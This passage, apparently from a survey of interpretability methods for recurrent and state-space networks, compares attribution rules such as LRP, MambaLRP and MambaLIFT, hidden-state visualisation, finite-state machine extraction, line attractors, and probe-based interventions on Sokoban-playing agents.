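The 2019 comparison of gate rules also includes contextual decomposition and uses tasks where the correct credit is known. Fifty LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, learned to add two numbers at random positions in a sequence. Another 50 learned to subtract the second number from the first. A faithful explanation should give all the credit to the two numbers. For subtraction, the first number's credit should rise with its value and the second's should fall, giving correlations of 1 and −1.

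| Method | Addition: credit on the two numbers | Subtraction: credit on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation with first number | Subtraction: correlation with second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Gradient × input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Deleting one input at a time | 99.8% | 25.4% | 0.99 | −0.69 |
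| LRP, half each | 54.1% | 42.3% | 0.08 | −0.29 |
| LRP, absolute value | 18.0% | 15.1% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| LRP, in proportion to value | 18.1% | 15.0% | 0.03 | −0.08 |

Unlike addition, subtraction depends on order, so the LSTM has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* suggests that contextual decomposition fails here because the gates are close to their limits, where splitting them into a sum is inaccurate. Deletion probably fails because the LSTM had never received a sequence with only one number.

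This is strong evidence that the first rule can trace a value through an LSTM, but not evidence about how it treats keywords that open gates. The comparison left out the markers that identify the numbers to add in the classic adding task, because it is unclear how much credit a marker should get. Like those keywords, a marker may act mainly on a gate.

A second test used an LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes from very negative to very positive. The test removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences, starting with those that had the highest credit. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and a deletion-based ranking scores 100, the LRP rule that gives all credit to the signal scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient × input 66. The three other LRP rules scored between −3 and 15.

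For sentences that the LSTM had misclassified, the test removed the words that counted most against the true class. LRP scored 49, contextual decomposition 36 and gradient × input 31. Deletion has an advantage in both tests because it computes credit as they do, by removing words.

These results come from small LSTMs and standard text tasks. Researchers have since adapted the approach to state-space models, including language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In state-space models, a different rule has worked better for one of the gates.

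### A weight for each past token

A state-space model such as Mamba updates its state linearly:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

In Mamba, the coefficients $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current token, which is how the model selects what to keep. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, substitute the update into itself, starting from $h_0 = 0$, and obtain

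$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} \bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j .$$

Each past token therefore has a weight in the present output. The factor $\bar B_j$ controls how strongly the model wrote the token to the state, the product gives the fraction that has survived, and $C_t$ controls how much of it the model reads out. Ali and his co-authors call the table of these weights hidden attention, because a transformer's attention layer also computes a weighted sum of past tokens.

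Mamba computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from each token and sets $\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $\bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t$, where $A$ is negative. A large step erases most of the old state and writes the new token strongly. With a single-number state, $A = -1$ and $B_t = C_t = 1$, three tokens might give:

| Token | Value $x_j$ | Step size $\Delta_j$ | Weight in $y_3$ | Credit (weight × value) |
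|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $2e^{-3.1} = 0.090$ | 0.090 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | $0.1e^{-3} = 0.005$ | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The credits add up to the output, 0.095, but the third token gets a credit of 0 despite having a large effect. It wrote nothing to the state and erased almost everything already there. If its step size had been 0.1, the output would have been 1.73. A real token can do the same. Mamba computes each channel's step size from all the channels, so a token with a value near zero in one channel can still clear that channel's state.

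The weights describe only the state-space part of one layer. A Mamba block also contains a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, a non-linear function called SiLU, and an output gate. Each channel has its own weights, and a small image model has 384 channels per layer, compared with three attention heads in a comparable transformer. Ali and colleagues average the weights over channels and multiply the results for successive layers to get one map. A second version also uses gradients to make the map specific to a class.

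They tested both versions on an image classifier by masking pixels and averaging accuracy as the masked share rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Masking the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and the gradient version did better, averaging 16.6 per cent against the simpler version's 18.8. Masking the least relevant first should preserve accuracy, and the simpler version did better, averaging 41.9 per cent against 39.6.

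*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) uses the same products of coefficients to estimate a token's total influence on all later outputs. It reports a strong bias towards recent tokens in three Mamba models. This result describes how the models tend to use their memory but does not explain any one output.

### Holding the coefficients fixed

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, extend LRP to the whole Mamba model. They begin with gradient × input and find three places where the total relevance changes on the way back:

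- In the state-space update, the gradient also passes through the coefficients. MambaLRP treats $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants.
- SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by a sigmoid of $x$. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid as a constant.
- At the output gate, gradient × input counts the product twice. With a signal of 2 and a gate of 0.9, each would get 1.8, a total of 3.6. MambaLRP halves both, so each gets 0.9.

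In the first two places, all the relevance goes to the signal, as in the usual LSTM rule. The output gate uses the half-and-half rule that did badly on LSTMs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried giving all the relevance at this gate to one side, but this worked less well, so the best rule seems to depend on the architecture.

To measure faithfulness, they removed features in order of relevance, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and recorded how the class score changed. The result is the area between the two curves, and higher is better:

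| Method | Film reviews (Mamba-130M) | Images (Vision Mamba) |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 1.19 | 2.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| MambaLRP, coefficients not fixed | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| MambaLRP, no halving at the output gate | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| MambaLRP, no SiLU rule | 1.94 | 4.62 |

Fixing the coefficients matters most by far. It makes the state-space update linear in the past inputs, so the credit for each input is its weight times its value. Credit then fades at the same rate as the stored content, whereas in a saturated $\tanh$ network the gradient can vanish while the information remains. But this test only compares fixed coefficients with raw gradients, which do not keep total credit constant, so it does not rule out a better way to give the coefficients credit.

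Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also had Mamba-130M summarise 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the ten tokens with the highest relevance for each new word were among the last few before it, but some came from across the whole document. In one example, the model wrote that an album came out in 1972, and MambaLRP gave high relevance to much earlier mentions of dates.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compares MambaLRP's image maps with recordings of where people looked, and finds better agreement on medical images than on natural ones. This comparison tests how plausible the maps are to people, but not how faithfully they reflect the model's computation.

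MambaLRP assigns each input token one credit for a chosen output. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, instead measure how much each token contributes to the representation of each later token, layer by layer. In the first version of Mamba, SiLU comes after a convolution that mixes several tokens, and SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. LaTIM applies SiLU to each token's part separately, which introduces an error that grows from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. When Pitorro and Treviso retrained a model without this SiLU, the error was zero and translation quality barely changed (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard measure). Retraining removes the approximation for new models but doesn't help explain an existing model's decisions.

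LaTIM did well on small models trained to copy a string of 50 tokens, where each copied token should depend on its original. The score is average precision, which is 1 if a map ranks all the correct pairs first. In Mamba-2, LaTIM's best version scored 0.86 and hidden attention scored 0.49. In the original Mamba, they scored 0.47 and 0.36, and MambaLRP scored 0.22. LaTIM's maps came from the layer where copying appeared to happen, which gives it an advantage over a method that combines all the layers.

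On translation, the result depends on whether the map comes from one layer or combines all of them. The alignment error rate compares a map with the correct word pairs, and lower is better. With hand-made German–English alignments and the smaller of two Mamba-1 models, LaTIM's best single layer had an error rate of 0.46. When both methods combined all layers, MambaLRP had 0.50 and LaTIM 0.68. Single layers are therefore better for finding matching words, but explaining a model's final output requires credit that has passed through every layer.

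### Giving selection its own credit

None of these methods would credit the third token in the example for erasing the state, because they all treat its step size as given. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, remove this restriction for VMamba, a state-space model for images. Their method explains the difference between the class score for an image and the score for a reference image. For a product of gate $g$ and signal $s$, with reference values $g^0$ and $s^0$, the shares are

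$$R_g = s^0\,\Delta g + \tfrac12\,\Delta g\,\Delta s, \qquad R_s = g^0\,\Delta s + \tfrac12\,\Delta g\,\Delta s ,$$

where $\Delta$ means the actual value minus the reference value. These are the Shapley values of the product. For the gate of 0.9 and the signal of 2, a reference with a gate of 0.1 and no signal gives the gate 0.8 and the signal 1.0. If the signal is 2 in the reference as well, the gate gets the whole difference of 1.6 and the signal gets 0. In the three-token example, a reference in which only the third step size differs, at 0.1, would give that step size the entire drop of 1.63.

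MambaLIFT reports separate shares of the credit for selection (the step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$), content that passes through the state, and content that skips it. It also calculates how much of the credit the state carried for at least one step.

Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT on 1,000 images they had not used to choose its settings, with the same kind of area measure as MambaLRP. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 to MambaLRP's 3.88 on the smaller VMamba, and 3.81 to 3.72 on the larger one. When they replaced pixels with a blurred version of the image, the advantage nearly disappeared, and on the larger model the two methods were statistically equivalent. MambaLIFT was also much slower, taking about 3 seconds per image instead of 0.06. Holding the coefficients fixed therefore seems to make pixel rankings only slightly worse.

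The separate shares are less reliable. Kakati and Puhan reran the smaller model with one mechanism in one block set to its reference value, and compared the change in the class score with that mechanism's credit. The rank correlation was 0.29 for content entering the state, −0.09 for selection and −0.11 for memory. Across the whole network, memory received 30 per cent of the credit for the difference in class score, but stopping the state from carrying differences forward raised the class score by 29 per cent of that difference.

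Credits can add up to the correct total and still not match the effect of switching off parts of the network, because the rules assign credit for interactions by convention and switching off a large part can change how the rest behaves. For very small changes, credit and effect agreed to within 0.14 per cent. The results also depend on the reference. Black and average-colour references gave almost the same total, but the rank correlation between their maps was only 0.11. The VMamba models had one state number per channel and no output gate, so the results may not carry over to language models.

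Methods that hold the coefficients fixed follow the recurrence closely and can trace stored content back to the tokens that supplied it. They assume that the model would have kept, erased and read out the same fractions if those tokens had been different. This assumption is reasonable for tracing where content came from, but it fails for a token that mattered because it protected or erased what the state already held. The surest way to detect such a token is to change it and run the model again.

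## Heat maps, state machines and fixed points as readings of the hidden state

Researchers often study what a model has stored by recording its hidden state while it runs and looking for patterns. This needs no baseline or altered inputs, and it can show what the state holds, which rerunning the model with one token changed cannot. As with a probe on the alarm model, though, a pattern does not show whether the readout used that information.

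### Cells that track quotes and line length

The best-known examples come from the LSTMs that Karpathy and colleagues trained on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. They coloured each character of a text according to the value of one memory cell, $\tanh(c_t)$. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly until the line break, so the cell seems to track the length of the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or inside the brackets after an "if". Another grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

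The quote cell retained information over a longer span than training directly rewarded. Gradients passed back through only 100 characters, but the cell stayed on throughout a quotation of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first learned to follow short quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

There is good evidence that these LSTMs used distant context. The best of them predicted both texts better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters, and it did especially well on characters that depend on something much earlier. But the quote cell may not be the source of this advantage, since other cells may hold the same information. The colours also show the memory cell before the output gate acts on it. No cell in these networks had an output gate that was always open, so the colours don't show how much of a cell's value reached the rest of the network.

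### Patterns across many units

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found in *LSTMVis* that single units with a clear meaning were rare in models of text and DNA, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas. Units were clearer in a model trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and off when it resolved.

A whole hidden state is usually shown as a heat map with one row for each unit and one column for each step. Strobelt et al. object that people read quantities poorly from colours and that hundreds of rows are hard to take in. Neighbouring rows also look related, although their order is arbitrary. Their tool draws each unit as a line instead. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the software finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches the data for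 other passages where the same units are active.

In an LSTM trained to predict the next word of *Wall Street Journal* articles, selecting "a very marked improvement" in LSTMVis brought up only other noun phrases. This suggests that the hidden state distinguishes noun phrases from verb phrases, but Strobelt and colleagues stress that the tool cannot confirm or deny such a hypothesis. They tested it separately by computing the on/off pattern for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated data set, and the patterns for the two kinds of phrase formed separate groups. This confirms that the hidden state contains the information, but doesn't show whether the LSTM's predictions relied on it.

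Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that a typical word changes almost every hidden unit and a typical unit responds to many words. They therefore measured each unit's average change when the model reads a given word, and used these averages to group related words and units. In an LSTM with 600 units per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar patterns of change, while "for" produced a very different one.

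They also give a formula that includes the readout and amounts to REAT without its gates. It credits the word at step $t$ with $u_i^\top (h_t - h_{t-1})$, the change that word made to the score for class $i$, where $u_i$ holds the readout's weights for that class. In the alarm model, the first alarm gets all the credit for the state, because the state doesn't change again. The groups of words and units leave out $u_i$, so they show which units react to a word whether or not the readout uses those units.

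### The DRLViz study

In *DRLViz*, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) used a heat map to study the memory of an agent that plays a version of the video game Doom. The agent must collect four items in a fixed order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. Collecting one out of order kills it. Each episode lasts at most 525 steps and puts the walls and items in new places. The agent sees only the 90 degrees in front of it, so it has to remember what it has already collected. Its memory is a GRU with 128 units, and the readout turns the GRU's state into probabilities for five actions.

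In the heat map, orange means a positive value, blue a negative one and grey a value near zero. The tool lines the map up with a replay of what the agent saw and did, and can sort the units by criteria such as how much they change. Three researchers who build such agents each spent 35 minutes exploring recordings of 20 episodes. One of them had designed the agent and the task and helped develop the tool.

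In an episode that began with the red armour in view, one expert noticed a unit that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on. The expert read it as a flag for "has seen the green armour". In another episode, which began with no armour in view, the unit was grey at the start. In a third, the green armour was visible from the start and the unit was orange throughout. The expert then concluded that the unit recorded whether the agent had seen any armour. But the unit also stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour, even with the red armour in view, so the expert added that it recorded this collection too.

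The final reading fits all these observations, but only because the expert adjusted it after each one. It needs testing on episodes the expert did not use to form it. An expert searching through 128 units can also easily find one that changes at an interesting moment by chance.

The other experts' readings have similar problems. The agent's designer found two units that stayed blue after the agent collected the health pack, and concluded that they recorded the collection. But the units had become active four steps before the agent reached the health pack, so they can't simply record its collection. They might respond to being close to it. The same expert saw the agent return to a dead end it had already escaped from, and concluded that its memory did not contain the dead end. But the agent's state might have held that memory without the agent using it.

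Jaunet and colleagues present the findings cautiously, as hints for forming hypotheses that researchers can then test outside the tool, for example with statistics.

### Activation and influence

DRLViz can also rank units by the total size of their activations, and the paper describes those at the top as the ones most involved in decisions. A small example shows why this need not be true. Suppose the state is $h = (0.9,\ 0.1)$ and the readout's weights are $w = (0,\ 5)$. The output is

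$$y = 0 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5 .$$

The first unit is bright in the heat map and contributes 0. The second is almost grey and contributes the whole 0.5.

When a model chooses among several actions, a unit with large readout weights has no effect on the choice if it adds the same amount to every action's score. A unit that is bright on the heat map but has no readout weight can still affect later choices by changing the next state. Multiplying activations by readout weights therefore gives only each unit's direct contribution to the scores at the current step.

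Jaunet and his co-authors anticipated this objection and reply that modern training methods make a large activation for an unused feature highly improbable. Weight decay, for instance, shrinks weights that don't help the model, so a unit that never helped would tend to fade. This is reasonable for a unit that is useless throughout training, but a unit that is useful at some moments can also be bright when it isn't being used. A unit that flags the health pack could stay bright while the agent turns round in a dead end, even if it has no influence on the turn. The paper's list of training settings also doesn't include weight decay or the other two methods in the reply, dropout and batch normalisation.

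*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) is a counterexample to the reply as a general rule. It compares two networks trained on the same cycling task, one with small readout weights and one with large ones. The two directions in which the state varied most were enough to reproduce the output almost perfectly in the first network ($R^2$ of 0.99), but reproduced almost none of it in the second ($R^2$ of 0.005). Most of the second network's activity therefore did not feed the output directly, although it may have helped to drive later states. This does not show how common the pattern is in game-playing agents.

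An experiment by Jaunet and colleagues gives some support to ranking units by activation. They used an easier task, in which the agent only has to collect health packs to survive, and a larger memory of 512 units. When they set the less active half of the units to zero, the agent survived for 494 steps on average instead of 504 and still collected about 38 health packs, so it largely didn't need those units on this task. However, the reply was about bright units, and testing it would mean removing those. Without a comparison in which they removed a random half, we also can't rule out that the memory was so redundant that any 256 units would have been enough.

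*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work suggesting that interpretable units matter no more to a network's performance than other units. It therefore studies the whole hidden state rather than single units, as does the research on finite-state machines.

### Finite-state machines

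A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next after each input. A Moore machine also attaches an action to each state. Unlike a heat map, it predicts what the agent will do.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains how to extract a state machine from a recurrent network. The procedure starts from $h_0$, feeds in each possible input and records the resulting vectors as new states. It then repeats this from each new state. For the alarm model, it finds two states, 0 and 1.

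The states of a large trained network rarely repeat exactly, so most methods first group similar ones. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained a small network to compress each hidden state into a code made only of −1, 0 and 1, and to rebuild the state from that code. They inserted this network into the recurrent loop, so the agent's memory had to pass through the code at every step. A second small network compressed the observations. Where the agent's performance fell, they trained the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they recorded the transitions between codes and merged states that were equivalent for the agent's behaviour.

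On artificial tasks where the correct state machine was known, Koul and colleagues' method of extracting one from the network recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 set-ups. For an agent that plays the Atari game Pong with a 32-unit GRU, the method gave a machine with only three states that still had the perfect score of 21. Each kind of observation led to the same state whatever the previous state had been, so they concluded that the agent needed no memory. The machine for Bowling had only one kind of observation, so the agent ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of actions. This would have been hard to notice by watching the agent play.

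Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, came to almost the opposite conclusion about Pong. They found that merging equivalent states had combined very different situations in the game. They kept the original machine, with nearly 400 states, and simplified only its diagram, for example by replacing a long stretch without choices with a single arrow. The simplified diagram showed only one point, reached once per round, where the screen determined which of three loops the machine entered next.

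To find out what the machine was responding to, they applied integrated gradients to two screens that led to different loops, using one screen as the baseline for the other. The method attributed the difference to the ball and the tips of the paddles. The machine was reacting to the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds, although the attribution looks like evidence of sensible strategy. When they forced the machine to take the same loop every time, it still scored 21. They could reduce the machines for all seven Atari games they studied to fixed sequences in this way, without any loss of score.

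One analysis therefore suggests that Pong needs the screen but no memory, and the other that it needs a memorised routine but not the screen. Both can be right about what is sufficient. Because the game is deterministic, the screen and the agent's position in its routine carry much the same information, and either can replace the other, as with the two alarms. Neither analysis shows which source of information the original GRU relied on for a particular move.

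Merging equivalent states also removes information about how the network stores the past. The buffer that stores all three alarms can end in eight states, but seven of them give the same answer to the query. Merging those seven leaves the same two states as in the latch, so the final machine describes only the network's behaviour.

An extracted machine can also behave differently from the original agent. The original Breakout agent scored 773, but the best machine extracted from it scored 423. After clearing the first board, the agent has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine didn't. Koul and his co-authors attribute this to poor reconstruction of rare states. Someone who relied on the machine to predict the agent's actions would have been wrong at that point.

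Randomness in the environment is another obstacle. One state machine for landing a simulated spacecraft kept 184 of its 195 decision points after pruning, and Danesh and colleagues found it hard to describe concisely. In randomised versions of the Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states. The compression may have caused this, or the agents may really have memorised many separate routines.

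Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe a general limitation in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The agent acts as if it followed the extracted state machine, but does not work that way internally. Some methods don't use the hidden state at all, such as one in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that fits a machine to recorded observations and actions alone. An extracted machine is still valuable for verification because researchers can prove things about it. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) notes that its proofs apply to the extracted machine and extend to the network only under extra conditions.

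### Line attractors

Grouping states suits a memory of a few distinct facts, but a network that weighs evidence needs something closer to a running total. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found one in networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, on three sets of reviews.

Their main example is an LSTM trained on reviews from the website Yelp. Although its units looked inscrutable one by one, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in its state. They then searched for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the input is zero:

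$$h^* \approx F(h^*, 0).$$

Researchers found about 500 fixed points in a recurrent sentiment classifier, arranged along a nearly straight curve. Without input, the hidden state quickly settled near this curve, called a line attractor, and then stayed almost still. Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and negative words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. The state's position on the line therefore records the balance of the evidence so far.

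To measure how long the effect of a word lasts, they approximated the LSTM near each fixed point by a linear model. If $x$ is the word and $k$ is the number of words that follow it, its effect on the final score along the line is approximately

$$\lambda^k\,(w^\top r)\,(\ell^\top J x).$$

The matrix $J$ converts the word into a change in the state, and $\ell$ picks out the part of that change that lasts. The vector $r$ is the direction in which the state then moves, $\lambda$ is the fraction of the effect that remains after each step, and $w$ holds the readout's weights. For the slowest-fading direction, $\lambda$ was so close to 1 that the effect took on the order of 1,000 words to fall to 37 per cent of its initial size, so about 84 per cent would remain after the 175 words of an average Yelp review. For the next slowest directions, the effect took about 100 words to fall to 37 per cent,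 so 17 per cent would remain after 175 words.

This is stronger evidence than a heat map because of the factor $w^\top r$. The direction $r$ ran along the line, which was aligned with the readout's weights, so moving the final state along it changes the score. In the example of the bright unit, the corresponding factor was 0. The account also does not depend on finding a single unit with a clear meaning, because it concerns directions.

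The linear model is accurate only over short stretches of text. Its error was about 10 per cent for a single step, but errors built up over a whole review until the predicted state diverged from the real one. It was also a much worse classifier than the LSTM. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse, so the poor performance came from the approximation rather than from linearity itself. The formula describes a word's immediate effect on the LSTM reasonably well, but is less reliable for an early word's effect on the final classification.

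The line also can't explain how the network handles word order, because a running total would count "bad" in "not bad" as negative. On the Yelp reviews, the LSTM was right 95.1 per cent of the time, compared with 93.4 per cent for a classifier that used only word counts. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that some unknown mechanism for negation contributes to the difference. On one set of film reviews, the word-count classifier did better than all four recurrent networks, so there may have been little beyond the running total to explain.

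Like the alarm model's state, a position on the line does not identify the events that led to it, so explaining one verdict requires measuring how far each word of the review moved the state.

Earlier work on text classification found that a network with $N$ classes keeps its evidence in $N-1$ dimensions, so tasks with more than two classes need more than a line. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) studied networks that identify what a user wants, such as adding a song to a playlist. Their seven intents would need six dimensions by that rule, but in one comparison four were enough for a GRU and five for an LSTM. As the network read each sentence, its hidden state moved through the state space and ended in a cluster for that sentence's intent, far out in a direction that matched the readout's weights for that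 intent.

On a second data set, where about 74 per cent of the sentences had the same intent, the clusters for rare intents were less distinct. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues measure how distinct the clusters are separately from how well they align with the readout. This matters because a network could form a clear cluster for a rare intent in its hidden state and still misclassify it, if the readout's weights for that intent pointed in the wrong direction.

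## Testing whether the hidden state drives decisions

Researchers can test whether a pattern in the hidden state affects a decision by intervening on the state. For the armour unit in the DRLViz study, this would mean switching the unit to its other value and observing whether the agent goes back to look for the armour.

A probe can suggest a target for an intervention on the hidden state. Some of the most detailed work combining probes and interventions is on agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

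### Probes on a puzzle-playing agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled area. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents are deep repeating ConvLSTMs (DRCs), LSTMs whose hidden state has the same grid layout as the board. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, so its hidden state holds 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates each layer three times before every move. The agent sees the whole board at each step, so it doesn't need memory to know where the boxes are, but it could use memory to keep a plan.

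In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to find such a plan. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations, using learned weights. One probe used the activations at a single square to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

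A probe might succeed just because it computes the answer from the current board. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation, and it did far worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but hardly helped those on the hidden state, so the agent seems to store each part of its plan at the square concerned.

This comparison rules out a plan that a linear probe could read directly off that part of the board, but not the possibility that the network has merely re-encoded the board in a more convenient form. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) raised this problem in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where they predicted the next five actions of several Sokoban agents. Access to the hidden state moderately improved predictions for a DRC, but access to a hidden layer did the same for an agent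 that shows no sign of planning. They concluded that better prediction alone can't distinguish a stored plan from an easier-to-read description of the board.

Even if a network has a real plan, it may not be storing that plan in memory. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also probed a network that has no hidden state and so computes everything afresh at each step. Their probe for future box movements did nearly as well on this network as on a DRC.

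### The smallest edit

To test whether a DRC uses its plan, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations until the probe gave a different answer, then checked whether the agent acted on the new answer. Let $p$ be the probe's weights for one answer, such as "up", and let $h$ be the activations. The probe's score for that answer is $h \cdot p$. To raise the score to at least a threshold $\alpha$ while changing the activations as little as possible, they used

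$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)}{|p|^2}.$$

Any change to $h$ has a part along $p$ and a part perpendicular to it. Only the part along $p$ affects the score, so the smallest sufficient edit lies entirely along $p$. Adding $p$ to $h$ raises the score by $|p|^2$, so the formula divides by $|p|^2$. If the score is already above $\alpha$, $h$ stays the same.

For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $p = (1, 2)$, the score is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 4$ and $|p|^2 = 5$. To reach a threshold of 14, the score has to rise by 10, so the edit adds $p$ twice and gives $h' = (4, 5)$. Bush and colleagues used a simpler edit that adds $p$ once, whatever the current score, which here would raise the score only to 9. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed the adaptive version to see effects on difficult levels. They also set the probe's scores for the competing directions to zero.

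The threshold $\alpha$ must be chosen as carefully as the baseline for an absent state. If it is too low, the agent carries on as before, and if it is too high, the agent starts to act at random. Taufeeque and colleagues searched for the value with the largest intended effect, so their results show what an edit can achieve at a well-chosen strength.

### Prediction and effect

They trained seven probes on difficult levels, and the table below compares four of them. The box-direction and agent-direction probes resemble those of Bush and colleagues. The other two predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next. The F1 score measures prediction. It combines how often the probe's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect. The other columns give the share of cases in which an edit changed the agent's action as intended:

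| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Effect of editing, average | Effect of editing, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box-direction probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead, and editing what it reads changed the action about half the time. This is good evidence that the agent uses the information. The next-box probe also predicted fairly well, but editing what it reads rarely had the intended effect. The F1 scores alone give no reason to expect such a large difference. The weak results also serve as a rough control, because they make it unlikely that any arbitrary edit to the hidden state would send the boxes where the experimenter wants.

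The best-case column allows for some moves the agent won't make. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits tended to fail when the new direction would trap a box, for example against a wall it would later have to leave. They therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without trapping the box.

Three tries will succeed more often than one even by chance. If each try independently had the average chance of success, at least one would work 87 per cent of the time for the box-direction probe, and 20, 16 and 13 per cent of the time for the other three probes. All four figures are close to the best-case results, so the box-direction probe's rise from 49.3 to 82.5 per cent doesn't show that avoiding traps explains the failures. Comparing success rates for safe and unsafe directions would be a better test.

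Agent-direction information can matter despite its low figure. On a specially made level with one box and two equally good routes, the unedited agent went right for three steps, turned back and went left. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent-direction information at the first step, the agent kept to whichever route they had chosen. On most levels, the plan for the boxes largely determines where the agent has to walk, so the agent-direction information has little additional effect.

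### Why the agent rebuilds its plan

The agent usually dropped an inferior plan once the editing stopped. On a nearly empty level, for example, edits to the box directions guided it for four steps. At the fifth step, with no edit, it computed a shorter route and took it.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this happens because they edited only the square that the box or agent currently occupied. The activations at the other squares still held parts of the old plan, which contradicted the edit. The network also receives the whole board at every step and can rebuild a plan from it. Similarly, setting $h_2$ to 0 in the alarm model has no lasting effect because the third alarm sets the state back to 1. The edits therefore show that the stored direction affects the current move, but not that the agent is committed to everything in its stored plan.

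Another experiment gives evidence that the hidden state carries useful results of computation from one step to the next. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan was worse than usual at the start of these circles, with an F1 score of 51 against 68 at comparable moments, and the plan improved faster during them. Taufeeque and colleagues then replaced each circle with the same number of steps in which the agent stood still and only updated its hidden state. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent went on to follow the same path for at least 30 steps. The benefit of circling therefore seems to come from the extra computation rather than the walking.

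### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read much of the plan without a probe by inspecting all 96 channels of the same agent by hand. They labelled 59 as path channels. Each of these is active at squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction, or combines several directions. Most of the other 37 hold either short-term information, such as the next action, or the positions of objects. Some have no clear meaning.

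Some path channels cover the near future and others the more distant future. Suppose two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel for the second crossing becomes active well in advance, while the matching short-term channel stays inactive until the first box has passed. This lets the network store both plans at the same square without mixing them up.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's value from the previous step to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board and the other channels. The channel could still respond to the present but could no longer store anything itself. This tests memory more directly than editing a probe's answer, which doesn't distinguish stored information from information the network has just computed.

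| Channels without memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

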